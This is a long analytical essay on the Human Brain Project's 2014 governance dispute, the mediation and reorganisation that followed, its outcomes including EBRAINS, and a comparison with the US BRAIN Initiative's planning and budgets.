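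Eighteen laboratories left with the cognitive subproject. Critics' accounts differ slightly on how they left. The open letter that followed described the laboratories as deleted from the plan, whereas Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the 18 lead scientists resigned over the change. Dehaene, at least, seems to have left by choice.

### The open letter

Mainen and others had tried to change the project from inside, including through its advisory boards, with what he called very minor effects. They then drafted the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which they sent on 7 July with about 150 signatures collected in roughly three days. Mainen said the hard part was finding a statement that scientists with different views of the problem could all sign.

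This may explain why the letter is mostly about procedure. The signatories complained of an "overly narrow approach" and declared the project "not on course", but did not set out a case against simulation. They wanted the coming review of the project to meet several conditions. The blogger orso castano (2014), in *Human European Brain Project*, reproduced the full list, which comes to this:

- The reviewers should be respected scientists with a range of approaches and no role in the project, and the Commission should publish their names.
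- The aims, procedures and results of the review should be public.
- The reviewers should have the power to make binding recommendations on whether to continue the project and each of its parts, and on how to divide the money.
- They should also set up an independent process for choosing partner projects.
- One or more of them should stay on as the core of an outside steering committee, without taking any funding from the project.

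If the Commission could not arrange such a review, the signatories wanted it to give the money to neuroscientists through ordinary competitive grants, such as those from the European Research Council. This resembled a stopping rule, but the signatories proposed it after the project had begun, and it depended on how the review was run rather than on the project's results.

They also pledged not to apply for partner projects and to urge their colleagues not to apply either. The pledge gave them leverage because partners had to bring in about half the budget and much of the data. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty. Signatures rose to nearly 600 within four days and eventually passed 800.

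### The project's answer

The project's members replied that the letter "saddened" them and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion. They said their fundamental aim was to serve researchers by building technologies that everyone would find useful. They added that the project was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthy work, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. This was a reasonable defence of having a focus, but the executives were distributing tens of millions of euros among many institutions, including their own. Mainen objected that they ran what amounted to a grant programme as if it were one person's laboratory.

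Markram was less conciliatory. He called the accusation of secrecy "entirely groundless" and attributed the criticism to a minority of participants. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project* he complained of scientists who believed rumours and "just want money for their next experiment". Many of the critics had an interest, since they could have applied for the grants they recommended, but that doesn't settle whether they were right about the project.

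Meier, who led the computing side, thought the project was no less open than other very large projects. He suggested that biologists were less used to projects of this size than physicists. Markram also accepted some changes that the advisory boards had proposed the week before. The leaders of the scientific subprojects would elect a chair who did not lead a subproject, and would elect the executives for terms of at most three years.

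Madelin replied for the Commission on 18 July. He welcomed the debate but considered the exact scope of the project "a matter for the project itself". Independent experts were still assessing the plan for the second phase, but he was "pretty confident" of a satisfactory outcome that would "unlock" the budget reserved for the project. The Commission had therefore set the money aside before it knew what the second phase would contain.

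### Would a detailed simulation explain cognition?

Markram's side argued that neuroscience had plenty of results but no way to combine them. One laboratory studies how molecules pass through the wall of a cell, another measures blood flow in whole regions of the brain while volunteers count, and hardly anyone can connect the two. *Brain in the Shell*, Haueis and Slaby's analysis of the project's planning documents, reports its leaders' claim that scientists had already collected most of the data they needed. The project would search these data for general principles, use the principles to predict what nobody had measured, and put everything into one model with several levels of detail.

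Researchers could then experiment on the model, for example by blocking one type of cell or testing a simulated drug, and follow the effects from molecules up to behaviour. No laboratory has that much control over a living human brain. On this view, researchers would come to understand cognition by building the machinery that produces it and changing the parts.

Some critics accepted this in principle but thought it premature. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that scientists lacked a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, and had no common format for recording experiments done under different conditions. Without such data, a simulation can match scientists' observations for the wrong reasons. Suppose researchers know only how often each of 100 neurons fires. The network has 9,900 possible one-way connections, and a vast number of wiring patterns could produce those 100 firing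 rates. A model with any of them would match the data, but most of these models would wrongly predict the effect of removing a neuron.

Other critics doubted that even a perfect copy would explain much. Someone who copied a computer atom by atom would learn little about the software it was running, and a copied brain might likewise produce memories and emotions without anyone understanding how. Frégnac and Laurent added that the project had no biological hypotheses for its simulations to test.

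The comparison with a computer is persuasive but slightly overstated. A copied computer would still help someone trying to work out its software, because they could stop it, change one part and run it again as often as they liked. Markram's side wanted to do the same with simulated experiments. But the copy has to be accurate, and researchers can check this only by comparing its behaviour with that of real brains. The 2014 plan cut back the experiments that would have provided the comparison. Haueis and Slaby noted that if the project's leaders valued simulated experiments above laboratory ones, they could even present the lack of comparison as freedom from the laboratory's limits.

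Supporters pointed out that many biologists had opposed the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome scientists had well-defined goals and faced mostly technical obstacles. They also rejected Frackowiak's description of the brain project as "a CERN for the brain", because physicists at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, share instruments to collect data and test specific hypotheses.

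The two sides were closer on the infrastructure. Mainen had built simulations for his own doctorate and thought databases and models of parts of the brain were "perfectly reasonable, if unambitious". Some advocates expected new concepts to keep coming from small groups. Critics therefore found the infrastructure the easiest part to support, though few would have said it was worth €1 billion.

### The Commission's reviews

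The experts Madelin had mentioned reported in September 2014. They recommended bringing neuroscience back into the project, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014), and the Commission asked the project's leaders to revise their plan.

A separate panel reviewed the first year of work, and the Commission published the panel's findings in early March 2015. The panel acknowledged decent progress in some subprojects but wanted "important corrective actions" by June. It asked for "simple, fair, and transparent" decision making (The Scientist, *Human Brain Project Reviewed*) and told the project's leaders to avoid unrealistic expectations "at all costs". In slides for its funders that September, the Human Brain Project (2015) summarised this as a "positive review".

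The Commission kept the names of this panel's members secret too, although the signatories had asked it not to. One of the signatories, James Bednar of the University of Edinburgh, thought the panel had confirmed many of their concerns. He strongly favoured computer models of the brain and hoped the project would survive, but would not have bet his own money on it.

### The mediation

Meanwhile a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, director of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, was examining the project. Accounts differ on who started the mediation. Pipa and colleagues write that several interested parties asked for it and that the project's board of directors formally began it in September 2014. The project's slides give October as the date of the board's decision. Research Professional News says the Commission requested the mediation, but the Commission credited the project.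 Scientific American says Markram initiated it in March 2015, but that is too late, because the mediators published their report that month. The board most likely began the mediation in the autumn of 2014, under pressure from the Commission and others.

The Commission's announcement shows that the report dates from March 2015. The project's management accepted the recommendations on 19 March of that year, and Marquardt then published the full report. Both the slides and Pipa and colleagues put it in March 2014, which is four months before the letter that led to it.

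The committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project, and it had some ties to both sides. Jülich housed one of the project's supercomputers, and Peter Dayan of University College London, a committee member, had signed the open letter. Even so, all but two members agreed with the critics on almost every point.

In their 53-page report, the mediators found serious conflicts of interest. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and therefore how the money was divided among 112 institutions. Several board members, including Markram, had voted on funding that went to their own projects. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards, so he was advising himself. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that he appointed members of the management team as well. Dayan said he could not remember a project of this size that was "so atrociously run".

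Pipa and colleagues list the committee's six main scientific recommendations:

1. Choose a single set of concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had.
2. Concentrate on fewer activities, in order of priority.
3. Develop several models that complement each other and cover different scales, together with the computing platforms they need.
4. Bring cognitive and systems neuroscience into the project. (Systems neuroscientists study how circuits of neurons work together.)
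5. Reserve part of the budget for open competitions, so that outside researchers could join.
6. Describe the mission and objectives clearly and faithfully to the public.

The committee was in effect asking for an endpoint, 17 months after the project had begun. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that it also wanted the project's leaders to break the planned simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems. That would make progress easier to check, because a model of one circuit can fail a specific test, but the project would have to give up the single goal that had made it famous.

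Some of the recommendations were hard to carry out together. The project's leaders had to reduce their activities while restoring a whole field of research, with less money than they had expected. The mediators themselves warned of reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies that were reluctant to become partners.

### The end of the three-person executive

The 22-member board of directors acted before either report was public. On 26 February 2015 it voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015), and took over the committee's decision-making. In March the board adopted the mediators' recommendations and created a group to design a new form of governance, with advice from the heads of organisations such as CERN and the European Space Agency.

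Cognitive neuroscience returned to the core. The project held an open competition and chose four new research projects in September, on which it planned to spend €8.9 million over two years, a tenth of the €89 million it expected from the Commission for that period. Every group in the project, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. These renewals gave managers regular opportunities to drop weak work, although the managers did not say in advance what results would end a group's funding.

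On 30 October 2015 the Commission announced that it had signed a partnership agreement with the reorganised project that allowed it to keep funding the work until 2020. It was confident that the agreement dealt with the neuroscientists' concerns. Earlier that year Mainen had been less sure, saying in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that nobody yet knew what the new governance would change in practice, or whether the project would carry out the wider scientific recommendations.

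Markram initially welcomed the Commission's review as constructive and expected it to help the project become a permanent research facility sooner. By autumn he had lost his place in the leadership and stopped attending internal meetings, and his managers had ordered him not to speak to journalists. The managers' slides from that September described the project as "moving to become" a European infrastructure. But their list of things to develop still began with a "working simulation of the brain", with no date and no description of what it would have to do.

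## The Human Brain Project after 2015, from simulated brain to shared infrastructure

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. Its scientists produced a detailed brain atlas, two unusual computers, an epilepsy method that is still being tested, and EBRAINS, an online service that gives other researchers access to the project's data, software and computing time. They had promised such a service in the grant proposal, although the public had mostly heard about the simulation.

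The Commission released its money in four phases. The Human Brain Project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, lists the number of publications from each phase. The last column shows that number divided by the length of the phase.

| Phase | Main change | Publications | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to March 2016 | Start-up, dispute and reorganisation | 370 | 148 |
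| April 2016 to March 2018 | Six platforms open to outside users | 704 | 352 |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | Platforms begin to merge into EBRAINS | 837 | 419 |
| April 2020 to September 2023 | Three scientific areas and six showcases | 1,209 | 345 |

The last phase produced the most publications because it was the longest. It produced fewer per year than the phase before, though some of its work was probably still unpublished when the count ended.

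### From six platforms to EBRAINS

In 2016 the project opened six platforms, including ones for running simulations, analysing hospital data and connecting a simulated brain to a robot. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific research director, recalled in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that the platforms were "rather independent" at first. The project's top management changed several times between 2016 and 2020.

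After the mediation, the managers tried to connect the work through co-design projects, in which scientists and engineers agreed on a detailed specification before the engineers built anything. One team, for example, studied how the brain uses vision to guide movement. Pipa and colleagues, in their assessment for the Commission, consider this approach much more successful than the project's early research on cognition. That research had rarely gone beyond what scientists elsewhere already knew, and it was unclear whether anyone else in the project used its data.

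EBRAINS officially opened in 2019, and the project's engineers spent the last phase fitting the platforms' tools into it. The managers also reduced the research to three areas concerned with networks in the brain, such as how its wiring varies between people. Teams presented the results in six showcases:

- a model of how the ageing brain's connections change
- simulated seizures for planning epilepsy surgery
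- simulated brain activity in waking and under anaesthetics
- object recognition by a robot with whiskers
- a simulated robot hand that turns objects in its fingers
- movement controlled by a model of the cerebellum and spinal cord

The showcases made the programme easier to follow, and they required groups that had worked separately to use each other's tools. But a demonstration can succeed without answering a scientific question. Research is still needed to show what the ageing model adds to the understanding of how individuals age, and Pipa and colleagues hope the model will support that research.

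### The atlas and the model of the hippocampus

The atlas is probably the project's most solid scientific result. Anatomists cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cells and scanned the slices. They then used the arrangement of the cells to map the brain's areas. The borders differ from person to person, so the atlas gives the probability that a point belongs to a given area. For example, a point that lay inside an area in seven brains out of ten would have a probability of 70%.

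The atlas maps more than 200 brain areas, and researchers can look up what is known about the connections and active genes in many of them. According to Scientific American, scientists used it to identify six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex. But part of the atlas would have existed without the project. BigBrain, a three-dimensional reconstruction of a single brain and the atlas's most detailed component, appeared in *Science* in 2013, the year the project began.

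The closest result to Henry Markram's original plan is a model of CA1, a region of the hippocampus important for memory. Scientists wrote software that builds a full-scale layout of a brain region from microscope images, and used it to map about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections in CA1. The whole human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons, and the map is only a starting point for simulating what the cells and connections do.

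To model the whole brain, the project's scientists mostly used their program The Virtual Brain, which divides the brain into regions and calculates the average activity of the neurons in each one. This takes far less computing power than simulating every cell, which Pipa and colleagues describe as not feasible for most researchers. They also report that the whole-brain models cannot yet represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition.

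### Two brain-like computers

Pipa and colleagues say an ordinary supercomputer typically takes several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large, detailed network of neurons. At three minutes per second, simulating a single day of learning would take half a year. Engineers have tried to avoid this delay with neuromorphic computers, whose hardware works somewhat like a network of neurons. The project supported two of these computers.

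SpiNNaker, developed in Manchester, contains a very large number of small digital processors that exchange brief signals, as neurons do. It calculates in steps of a thousandth of a second and runs at the same speed as a real brain, which makes it suitable for controlling robots. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that physically imitate neurons. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so it simulates a day of activity in about nine seconds, but it can only run networks small enough to fit on its chips.

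Both machines came from earlier projects. The Human Brain Project paid for most of the software that let outside scientists use them, and helped develop a second generation of chips. A team used SpiNNaker to run the first real-time simulation of a small circuit of the cortex, although other groups later did the same on newer conventional machines. SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden, now sells the second version of SpiNNaker and has run pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

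These machines did more to fulfil the proposal's promise of brain-like computing than its promise of understanding the brain. During the project, interest in them also shifted from modelling the brain to reducing the energy used by artificial intelligence. Pipa and colleagues say the term "artificial intelligence" did not appear in the original proposal.

The Human Brain Project's medical work was uneven. In its brochure, the project describes an implant that sends camera images to the brain, which researchers have tested in monkeys and a small number of blind people. It also credits its computer models with guiding the placement of electrodes that helped paralysed patients to walk. The project presents its platform for analysing hospital data as a network of 60 European centres, but according to Pipa and colleagues, the platform has had only limited use.

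### The virtual epileptic patient

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a third of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures begin, but this tissue is hard to locate. About 40% of drug-resistant patients continue to have seizures after surgery, and the success rate has barely improved in 50 years, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*.

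The neuroscientist Viktor Jirsa and his colleagues in Marseille developed a method called the virtual epileptic patient. It has four steps:

1. Doctors scan the patient's brain with magnetic resonance imaging, which shows its shape and the main bundles of fibres connecting its regions.
2. A program turns the scans into a network, with equations for each region that can produce seizure-like activity.
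3. Doctors record real seizures through electrodes inside the patient's brain, and the program adjusts the equations until the simulated seizures resemble the recordings.
4. The adjusted values indicate which regions are most likely to start a seizure, and surgeons can compare these regions with the ones they were planning to remove.

The researchers first tried the method on patients who had already had surgery. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that, among patients who still had seizures, an average of about 41% of the regions the model picked out counted as false positives, a larger share than among patients whose operations had worked. The researchers suggested that many of these regions were causing seizures and that surgeons had left them in place. That would strongly support the model, but the same result would appear if the model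 made more mistakes in difficult cases.

A trial can distinguish between these explanations. EPINOV began in June 2019 with a planned 356 patients in 11 French hospitals, or 13 according to Pipa and colleagues. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software* describes it as a randomised trial with two groups. Surgeons plan operations with the model's results in one group and without them in the other. If the method works, more patients in the first group should become seizure-free.

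The trial has not yet reported whether this happened. The project's brochure gave 2025 as the trial's expected end date. At the EBRAINS summit that year, Jirsa presented "first insights" and a colleague described two patients. In one case the model indicated that removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures, but nobody performed that smaller operation, so the prediction was not tested. EBRAINS expects the evaluation phase to end by late 2026, with the analysis to follow. The commercial version of the software will then need further testing before hospitals can use it.

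Some official descriptions go beyond this evidence. Pipa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that EPINOV had "validated" the approach, but in the next sentence they said they expected the results within months. EBRAINS (2026) announced in June that surgeons could use the models to find the source of seizures more precisely and plan better operations, which is what the trial is meant to test.

### The Commission's ten-year assessment

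Pipa and his four colleagues completed their assessment in July 2024. The Commission appointed them as independent experts and published their names, as the protesters of 2014 had wanted for an earlier review. All five had taken part in previous reviews of the project, so they knew the work well, but their own advice may have partly shaped the course they were judging. They worked mainly from reports by the project and the Commission, and interviewed people within the project. They list no interviews with outside critics.

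They define the project's "specific objective" as developing a digital infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, share and model data, so as to better understand the brain and its diseases. By this standard the project largely succeeded, because EBRAINS exists and people use it. A few pages later they quote the original proposal, including its second aim of emulating the brain, but they do not explain why they judge the project only by its infrastructure.

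The assessment's main numerical evidence is that the project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 key performance indicators. Pipa and colleagues write that the project itself established these indicators, but they do not list all 15, give the targets or explain when the project set them. Some measured how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed data to it. EBRAINS did not exist under that name until about halfway through the project, so the project's managers must have chosen these indicators late or adapted older ones that counted users of the six platforms.

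It is also unclear whether the project met the other six targets exactly or missed them, and by how much. The score of nine out of 15 depends on how difficult the targets were. A total of 1,491 institutions would be almost three times a target of 500, but would fall short of a target of 2,000.

The usage figures are still some evidence that EBRAINS reached users outside the project's core. In the year to September 2023, it had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. The project had only 155 core partner institutions, so more than 1,300 of the institutions using EBRAINS were outside the core, even if every partner used it. Pipa and colleagues caution that the figures may be biased because they do not separate people who logged in only once, and that nobody knows the exact number of outside users. They also report that the human atlas, one of the most popular tools, had about 1,500 monthly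 users in 2024, which is respectable for a specialised scientific service but much smaller than the total of 8,475.

Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that the brain "is still not fully understood", which is unsurprising after only ten years. They call the progress towards understanding it "significant", but none of the indicators they describe measures how much closer scientists came.

Their detailed chapters are more critical than their summary. They found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented" and reported that little of it had reached EBRAINS. The links between robotics and the rest of the research were incomplete. Even late in the project, scientists were studying subjects with no clear connection to its models, such as personality traits and the effect of kidney disease on thinking.

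### "Bits of the brain"

The project's critics also complained of fragmentation. Yves Frégnac, who had remained a member after criticising the project in 2014, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." He saw clever applications but no integration of scales from molecules to behaviour, which had been the main scientific argument for such a large project. Jirsa, who sat on the project's board, partly agreed. He said the robotics group still had "zero link" to the groups doing clinical work.

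Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist in Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough. That is a natural hope for a project about understanding the brain, but a harsh test for an infrastructure, since telescope builders are not normally expected to discover a new law of physics. Wolf and the Commission's experts could accept the same list of results and still disagree about whether the project had succeeded, because they judged it by different aims.

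David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never part of the project, thought it had lacked a list of important and reasonable questions. "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain," he said. His criticism is the most damaging of the three because it also applies to infrastructure. Engineers can choose data and tools more sensibly if they know which questions scientists want to answer with them. The co-design projects were an attempt to do this, but they began only after the reorganisation.

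Some outsiders were more favourable, including John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative. He defended the emphasis on gathering data and called EBRAINS a valuable tool. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge credited the project with creating communities of scientists who share goals, but doubted that it would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the exaggerated promise secured the funding for the useful infrastructure but also gave people grounds for calling the project a failure.

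### Who paid the €607 million

Sources agree that the project cost €607 million but differ on who paid. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole amount as EU funding. Scientific American reports that €406 million came from the EU, and the project's brochure says the total includes contributions from partners. The €406 million figure is almost certainly right, because the brochure is consistent with it and the project had little reason to understate the EU's share. That would leave about €201 million from other sources.

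The project was announced at €1 billion, about half of it to come from the Commission. The Commission provided roughly four-fifths of its intended share, and the other funders about two-fifths of theirs. This largely confirmed the doubts Frégnac and Laurent had expressed in 2014 about the partners' money.

### EBRAINS in 2026

European governments put EBRAINS on their joint list of priority research facilities in 2021. The listing did not guarantee funding, although Pipa and colleagues write that it "ensures sustainable access" for researchers. In March 2023, six months before the project ended, the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running. It reopened the competition in June after negotiating with the project.

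The second application succeeded. EBRAINS announced a grant of €38 million for 2024 to 2026, shared among 59 institutions in 16 countries. That is less than €13 million a year, about a third of what the EU had spent annually on the Human Brain Project. The rejection of the first application was one of the few times the Commission refused money, but it had not said beforehand what would lead it to close the service.

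Another competition, with a budget of €32 million, opened in March 2026 and closed on 16 June, according to the grants directory reflecta. The Commission's requirements, listed in CORDIS's *Implementing digital services to empower neuroscience research*, include new AI tools and services robust enough for hospitals and small companies. The call names EBRAINS as the infrastructure to support, and EBRAINS's leaders planned to apply for the full amount. No award seems to have been announced by early October, less than three months before the existing grant ends.

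EBRAINS is also looking for a permanent legal form. It is a non-profit association in Brussels with 11 national branches and depends on membership fees and temporary EU projects. Its leaders want to turn it into a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body through which several countries can run a digital service together. EBRAINS is using a separate EU grant of €1.43 million to prepare the rules and financial plan between June 2026 and November 2027. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, full operation would last from 2029 to 2036.

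EBRAINS has grown to more than 10,000 users since the project ended. There is also some independent evidence that its software is good. SPEC CPU 2026, a set of programs that companies use to compare processors, includes NEST, one of the simulators available through EBRAINS. The benchmark's publishers had no obvious reason to favour the Human Brain Project, although a program that is useful for testing processors may still reveal little about the brain.

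EBRAINS has no single overarching goal, as The Scientist's *EBRAINS Crowdsources the Future of European Neuroscience* reports. In 2026 its leaders invited neuroscientists to propose priorities for the next decade and discussed 139 proposals at a two-day meeting. Jirsa, now EBRAINS's chief scientific officer, said that shared resources make neuroscience easier but that the benefits are less obvious to funders. He wanted to show funders medical and other practical applications, while some users asked for easier-to-use software.

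### A return to half of the proposal

The grant proposal promised an infrastructure first, and in 2015 the mediators publicly asked the project to choose objectives it could achieve. The managers therefore did not invent the infrastructure in 2023 to disguise a failed simulation. Judged against Markram's talk alone, the project seems simply to have replaced its goal, since he promised a simulated brain and it delivered a collection of data and tools.

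But the proposal also promised to emulate the brain's capabilities, and the project's leaders never clearly gave that up. In their closing brochure, they still call large, detailed brain simulations the "original aim" and expect more powerful supercomputers to help achieve it. In effect, they postponed the simulation until after the project, when nobody would be reviewing it. The project was supposed to improve people's understanding of the brain, but the number of institutions using EBRAINS became evidence of its success. Measuring success this way was goal substitution, even though building the infrastructure was a return to the written plan.

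Pipa and colleagues praise the managers' flexibility in "redefining goals". Some flexibility was necessary because the first plan was unrealistic and AI changed quickly during those ten years. The managers could have combined it with accountability by publishing in 2015 what EBRAINS had to provide by 2023, how many outside scientists should be using it, and which questions about the brain it should help them answer. The Commission's experts could then have assessed the project against firmer criteria than nine indicators out of 15.

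Even that would have set an endpoint only for the construction work. Amunts, who now co-leads EBRAINS, says that "every infrastructure needs to be a living infrastructure". The data in EBRAINS need curating and its software needs updating for as long as people use it, so the Commission and the member countries will have to keep deciding whether it is worth the cost.

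## The US BRAIN Initiative, a mission defined as building tools

The planners of the American brain programme made tools their priority from the start, whereas the Human Brain Project's managers turned to shared tools after a crisis. President Barack Obama announced the Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative on 2 April 2013, about two months after the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project. He wanted technologies that would show "how individual brain cells and complex neural circuits interact at the speed of thought".

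### A year of planning

American neuroscientists had many of the same doubts as their European colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, many feared that the programme would take money from other brain research to pursue vague and possibly unattainable goals. In the podcast interview *The BRAIN Initiative*, William Newsome of Stanford University told Weiler that Obama first hinted at the project in his State of the Union address, and that researchers around the country were "in a tizzy" because they had heard nothing about it. The idea came from meetings sponsored by the Kavli Foundation, a private science funder with contacts in the White House.

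Francis Collins, then director of NIH, asked Newsome and Cornelia Bargmann of the Rockefeller University to lead a working group of 15 scientists. Newsome suspected the job was a "fool's errand" because nobody could promise that Washington would follow the group's advice. The group held four workshops in the summer of 2013, where it also took public comments, and released an interim report in September. It then consulted the Society for Neuroscience (SfN), the field's largest professional body, as well as doctors' societies and patient groups. The interim report listed nine broad areas of research, and Bargmann admitted that "we haven't made the toughest decisions yet" (The Scientist's *Preliminary BRAIN Plans*).

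The group finished its plan, NIH's *BRAIN 2025*, in June 2014, a month before European scientists sent their open letter. By then NIH had committed only $40 million for the first year and $100 million for the second, so the Americans did most of their arguing before most of the money was spent. The planners also assumed that the money would be added to NIH's existing funding for brain research, which removed one of the main reasons for other neuroscientists to object.

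The working group indulged in some hype when it compared its task to the Apollo programme. Thomas Insel, then head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told Scientific American that members of Congress "always want to know what the new idea is". The magazine suspected that the moonshot label was mostly clever publicity for an ordinary competition for research grants.

### What the working group promised

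The group chose seven priorities:

- a census of the brain's cell types, with ways to target each type
- wiring maps, from single connections to the whole brain
- methods for recording many neurons at once
- methods for switching neurons on or off, to test what they cause
- theory and data analysis
- devices for, and studies of, the human brain
- the combination of all of these to explain how brain activity produces thought, emotion and action

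The first five years, from fiscal 2016 to 2020, would go mainly to developing tools, and the next five to using them for discoveries. The group recommended that NIH's spending rise to $400 million a year in the first phase and continue at $500 million a year in the second, a total of $4.5 billion, according to SfN's *NIH Seeks $4.5 Billion Over 10 Years for BRAIN Initiative* (2014). It called these estimates "extremely optimistic". The budget left out the cost of getting new brain implants approved for patients, which might be another $100 million or $200 million for each implant.

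Outsiders could check many of the promises. Within five years, for example, scientists were to complete the census in two regions, perhaps the retina and the spinal cord, and a preliminary census in at least four others. They were also to make the work ten times faster. These were milestones rather than endpoints. The group did not expect researchers to reach all of them, and wanted the programme's future leaders to be free to drop any that became less important.

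The last priority was much harder to check. The group called "a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function" the most important outcome, but didn't say how anyone would recognise it. The Human Brain Project's proposal had a similar combination of definite infrastructure and an indefinite scientific aim. The American planners were clearer about how to judge the infrastructure. In the short run, NIH could check whether other scientists had access to the new tools and data. Later, the best sign of a tool's value would be its use outside the laboratory that developed it. In the long run, the measure would be scientific and medical advances. The group said NIH should identify the areas that "should be terminated", but set no condition for termination. It also suggested that scientists might have to share their data on time to get their grants renewed each year. This would have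 been a stopping rule for individual projects, based on sharing rather than results.

NIH divided the money among many competing teams. By 2024 it had spent roughly $4 billion on more than 1,500 projects, an average of about $2.7 million each. Outside scientists reviewed the applications, so no single laboratory head could steer the programme towards their own theory. But small teams can't easily build large, expensive machines. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a dedicated centre for this, costing about $100 million a year, in *Establish a $100M National Lab of Neurotechnology for Brain Moonshots*.

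Halfway through, Collins appointed a second working group to assess progress against the original plan and look for new opportunities (NIH, 2019). The group held public workshops in Boston, Chicago and Houston and invited comments on its draft. It already had a published list of objectives to work from, whereas Europe's mediators had to demand clear objectives before they could assess whether the Human Brain Project was meeting them.

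### Cell types, wiring and recordings

The cell census is the clearest success. Every cell in the body carries essentially the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones, so scientists can sort cells by which genes are active. In December 2023, researchers led by the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle published an atlas of the whole mouse brain, sorting about 4 million cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses and, at the finest level, 5,322 clusters. A first survey of the human brain, published two months earlier, distinguished more than 3,000 groups of cells.

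Newsome says that scientists now know every cell type in the mouse brain. Whether they do depends on what counts as a type, since the atlas gives 34, 338 or 5,322 types according to how finely it divides the cells. The working group anticipated this problem and made agreement on the criteria one of its five-year goals. As with the human genome, scientists need a convention for calling the catalogue complete. But they can check each other's sorting and divide a group further if they find differences within it.

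Wiring maps have progressed from very small brains to pieces of larger ones. In October 2024 an international consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. In 2014 the working group had called it "an exceptional tour de force" to record identified cells and trace their connections in one study.

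Both maps are far smaller than a map of a whole mouse or human brain would be. By the working group's estimates, a mouse's brain has about 700 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a human brain about 1,000 times as many as a mouse's. The BRAIN Initiative was also only partly responsible for this progress. The American intelligence agencies' research office helped fund the mouse map, and the Allen Institute and the Janelia Research Campus, both privately funded, were already studying cell types and wiring when the initiative began.

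Recording has improved too, although the size of the gain depends on the starting point. Newsome remembers studying one neuron at a time and ending a year with two or three hundred. He says researchers can now easily record hundreds or thousands in one experiment, and one team claims to have recorded a million, a result he wanted others to verify. But his own working group wrote in 2014 that scientists could already record from hundreds of neurons at once, so a fair comparison is with the best laboratories of that year rather than the methods Newsome used for most of his career.

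### The budget from 2022 to 2026

Congress funds the initiative through two streams. The base is part of the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes, and the other stream came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which also paid for the first Cancer Moonshot. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures up to fiscal 2025, and The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, explains those for 2026.

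| Fiscal year | Cures Act, $ million | Base, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 152 | 468 | 620 |
| 2023 | 450 | 230 | 680 |
| 2024 | 172 | 230 | 402 |
| 2025 | 91 | 230 | 321 |
| 2026 | 195 | 234 | 429 |

The BRAIN Initiative's funding reached a record in 2023 because its Cures Act payment rose by $298 million, while Congress cut its base funding by $238 million. The Cures payments then fell on a schedule set in 2016, but Congress did not restore the base funding, so total funding dropped by 40% in one year.

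From 2022 to 2025 the programme nevertheless received an average of $506 million a year, almost exactly what the working group had recommended for its second phase, not adjusted for inflation. But it lacked the steady commitment that the group thought would attract talented scientists. A laboratory that hires people for a five-year project when the programme's annual budget is $680 million can't easily keep them if the budget drops to $321 million.

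The Cures Act money ended with fiscal 2026, but NIH says the programme will continue for as long as Congress provides base funding, and that the amount will determine its size. In the spring of 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the next year, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. Without Cures Act money, Congress would have to double the base funding to provide that. House Appropriations Committee Democrats note that the House bill for fiscal 2027 contains no direct funding from the Act. According to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), published in June, the fiscal year would almost certainly begin on a temporary extension of existing funding, before Congress had agreed on a full budget.

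In November 2025 the initiative published a plan for another ten years. Its priorities are to connect its databases, develop treatments that target particular brain circuits, study the human brain and combine neuroscience with AI. The emphasis on treatment changes the programme's aim. The first working group had said that the programme was not directed at specific diseases, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) describes the programme's first decade as "disease-agnostic".

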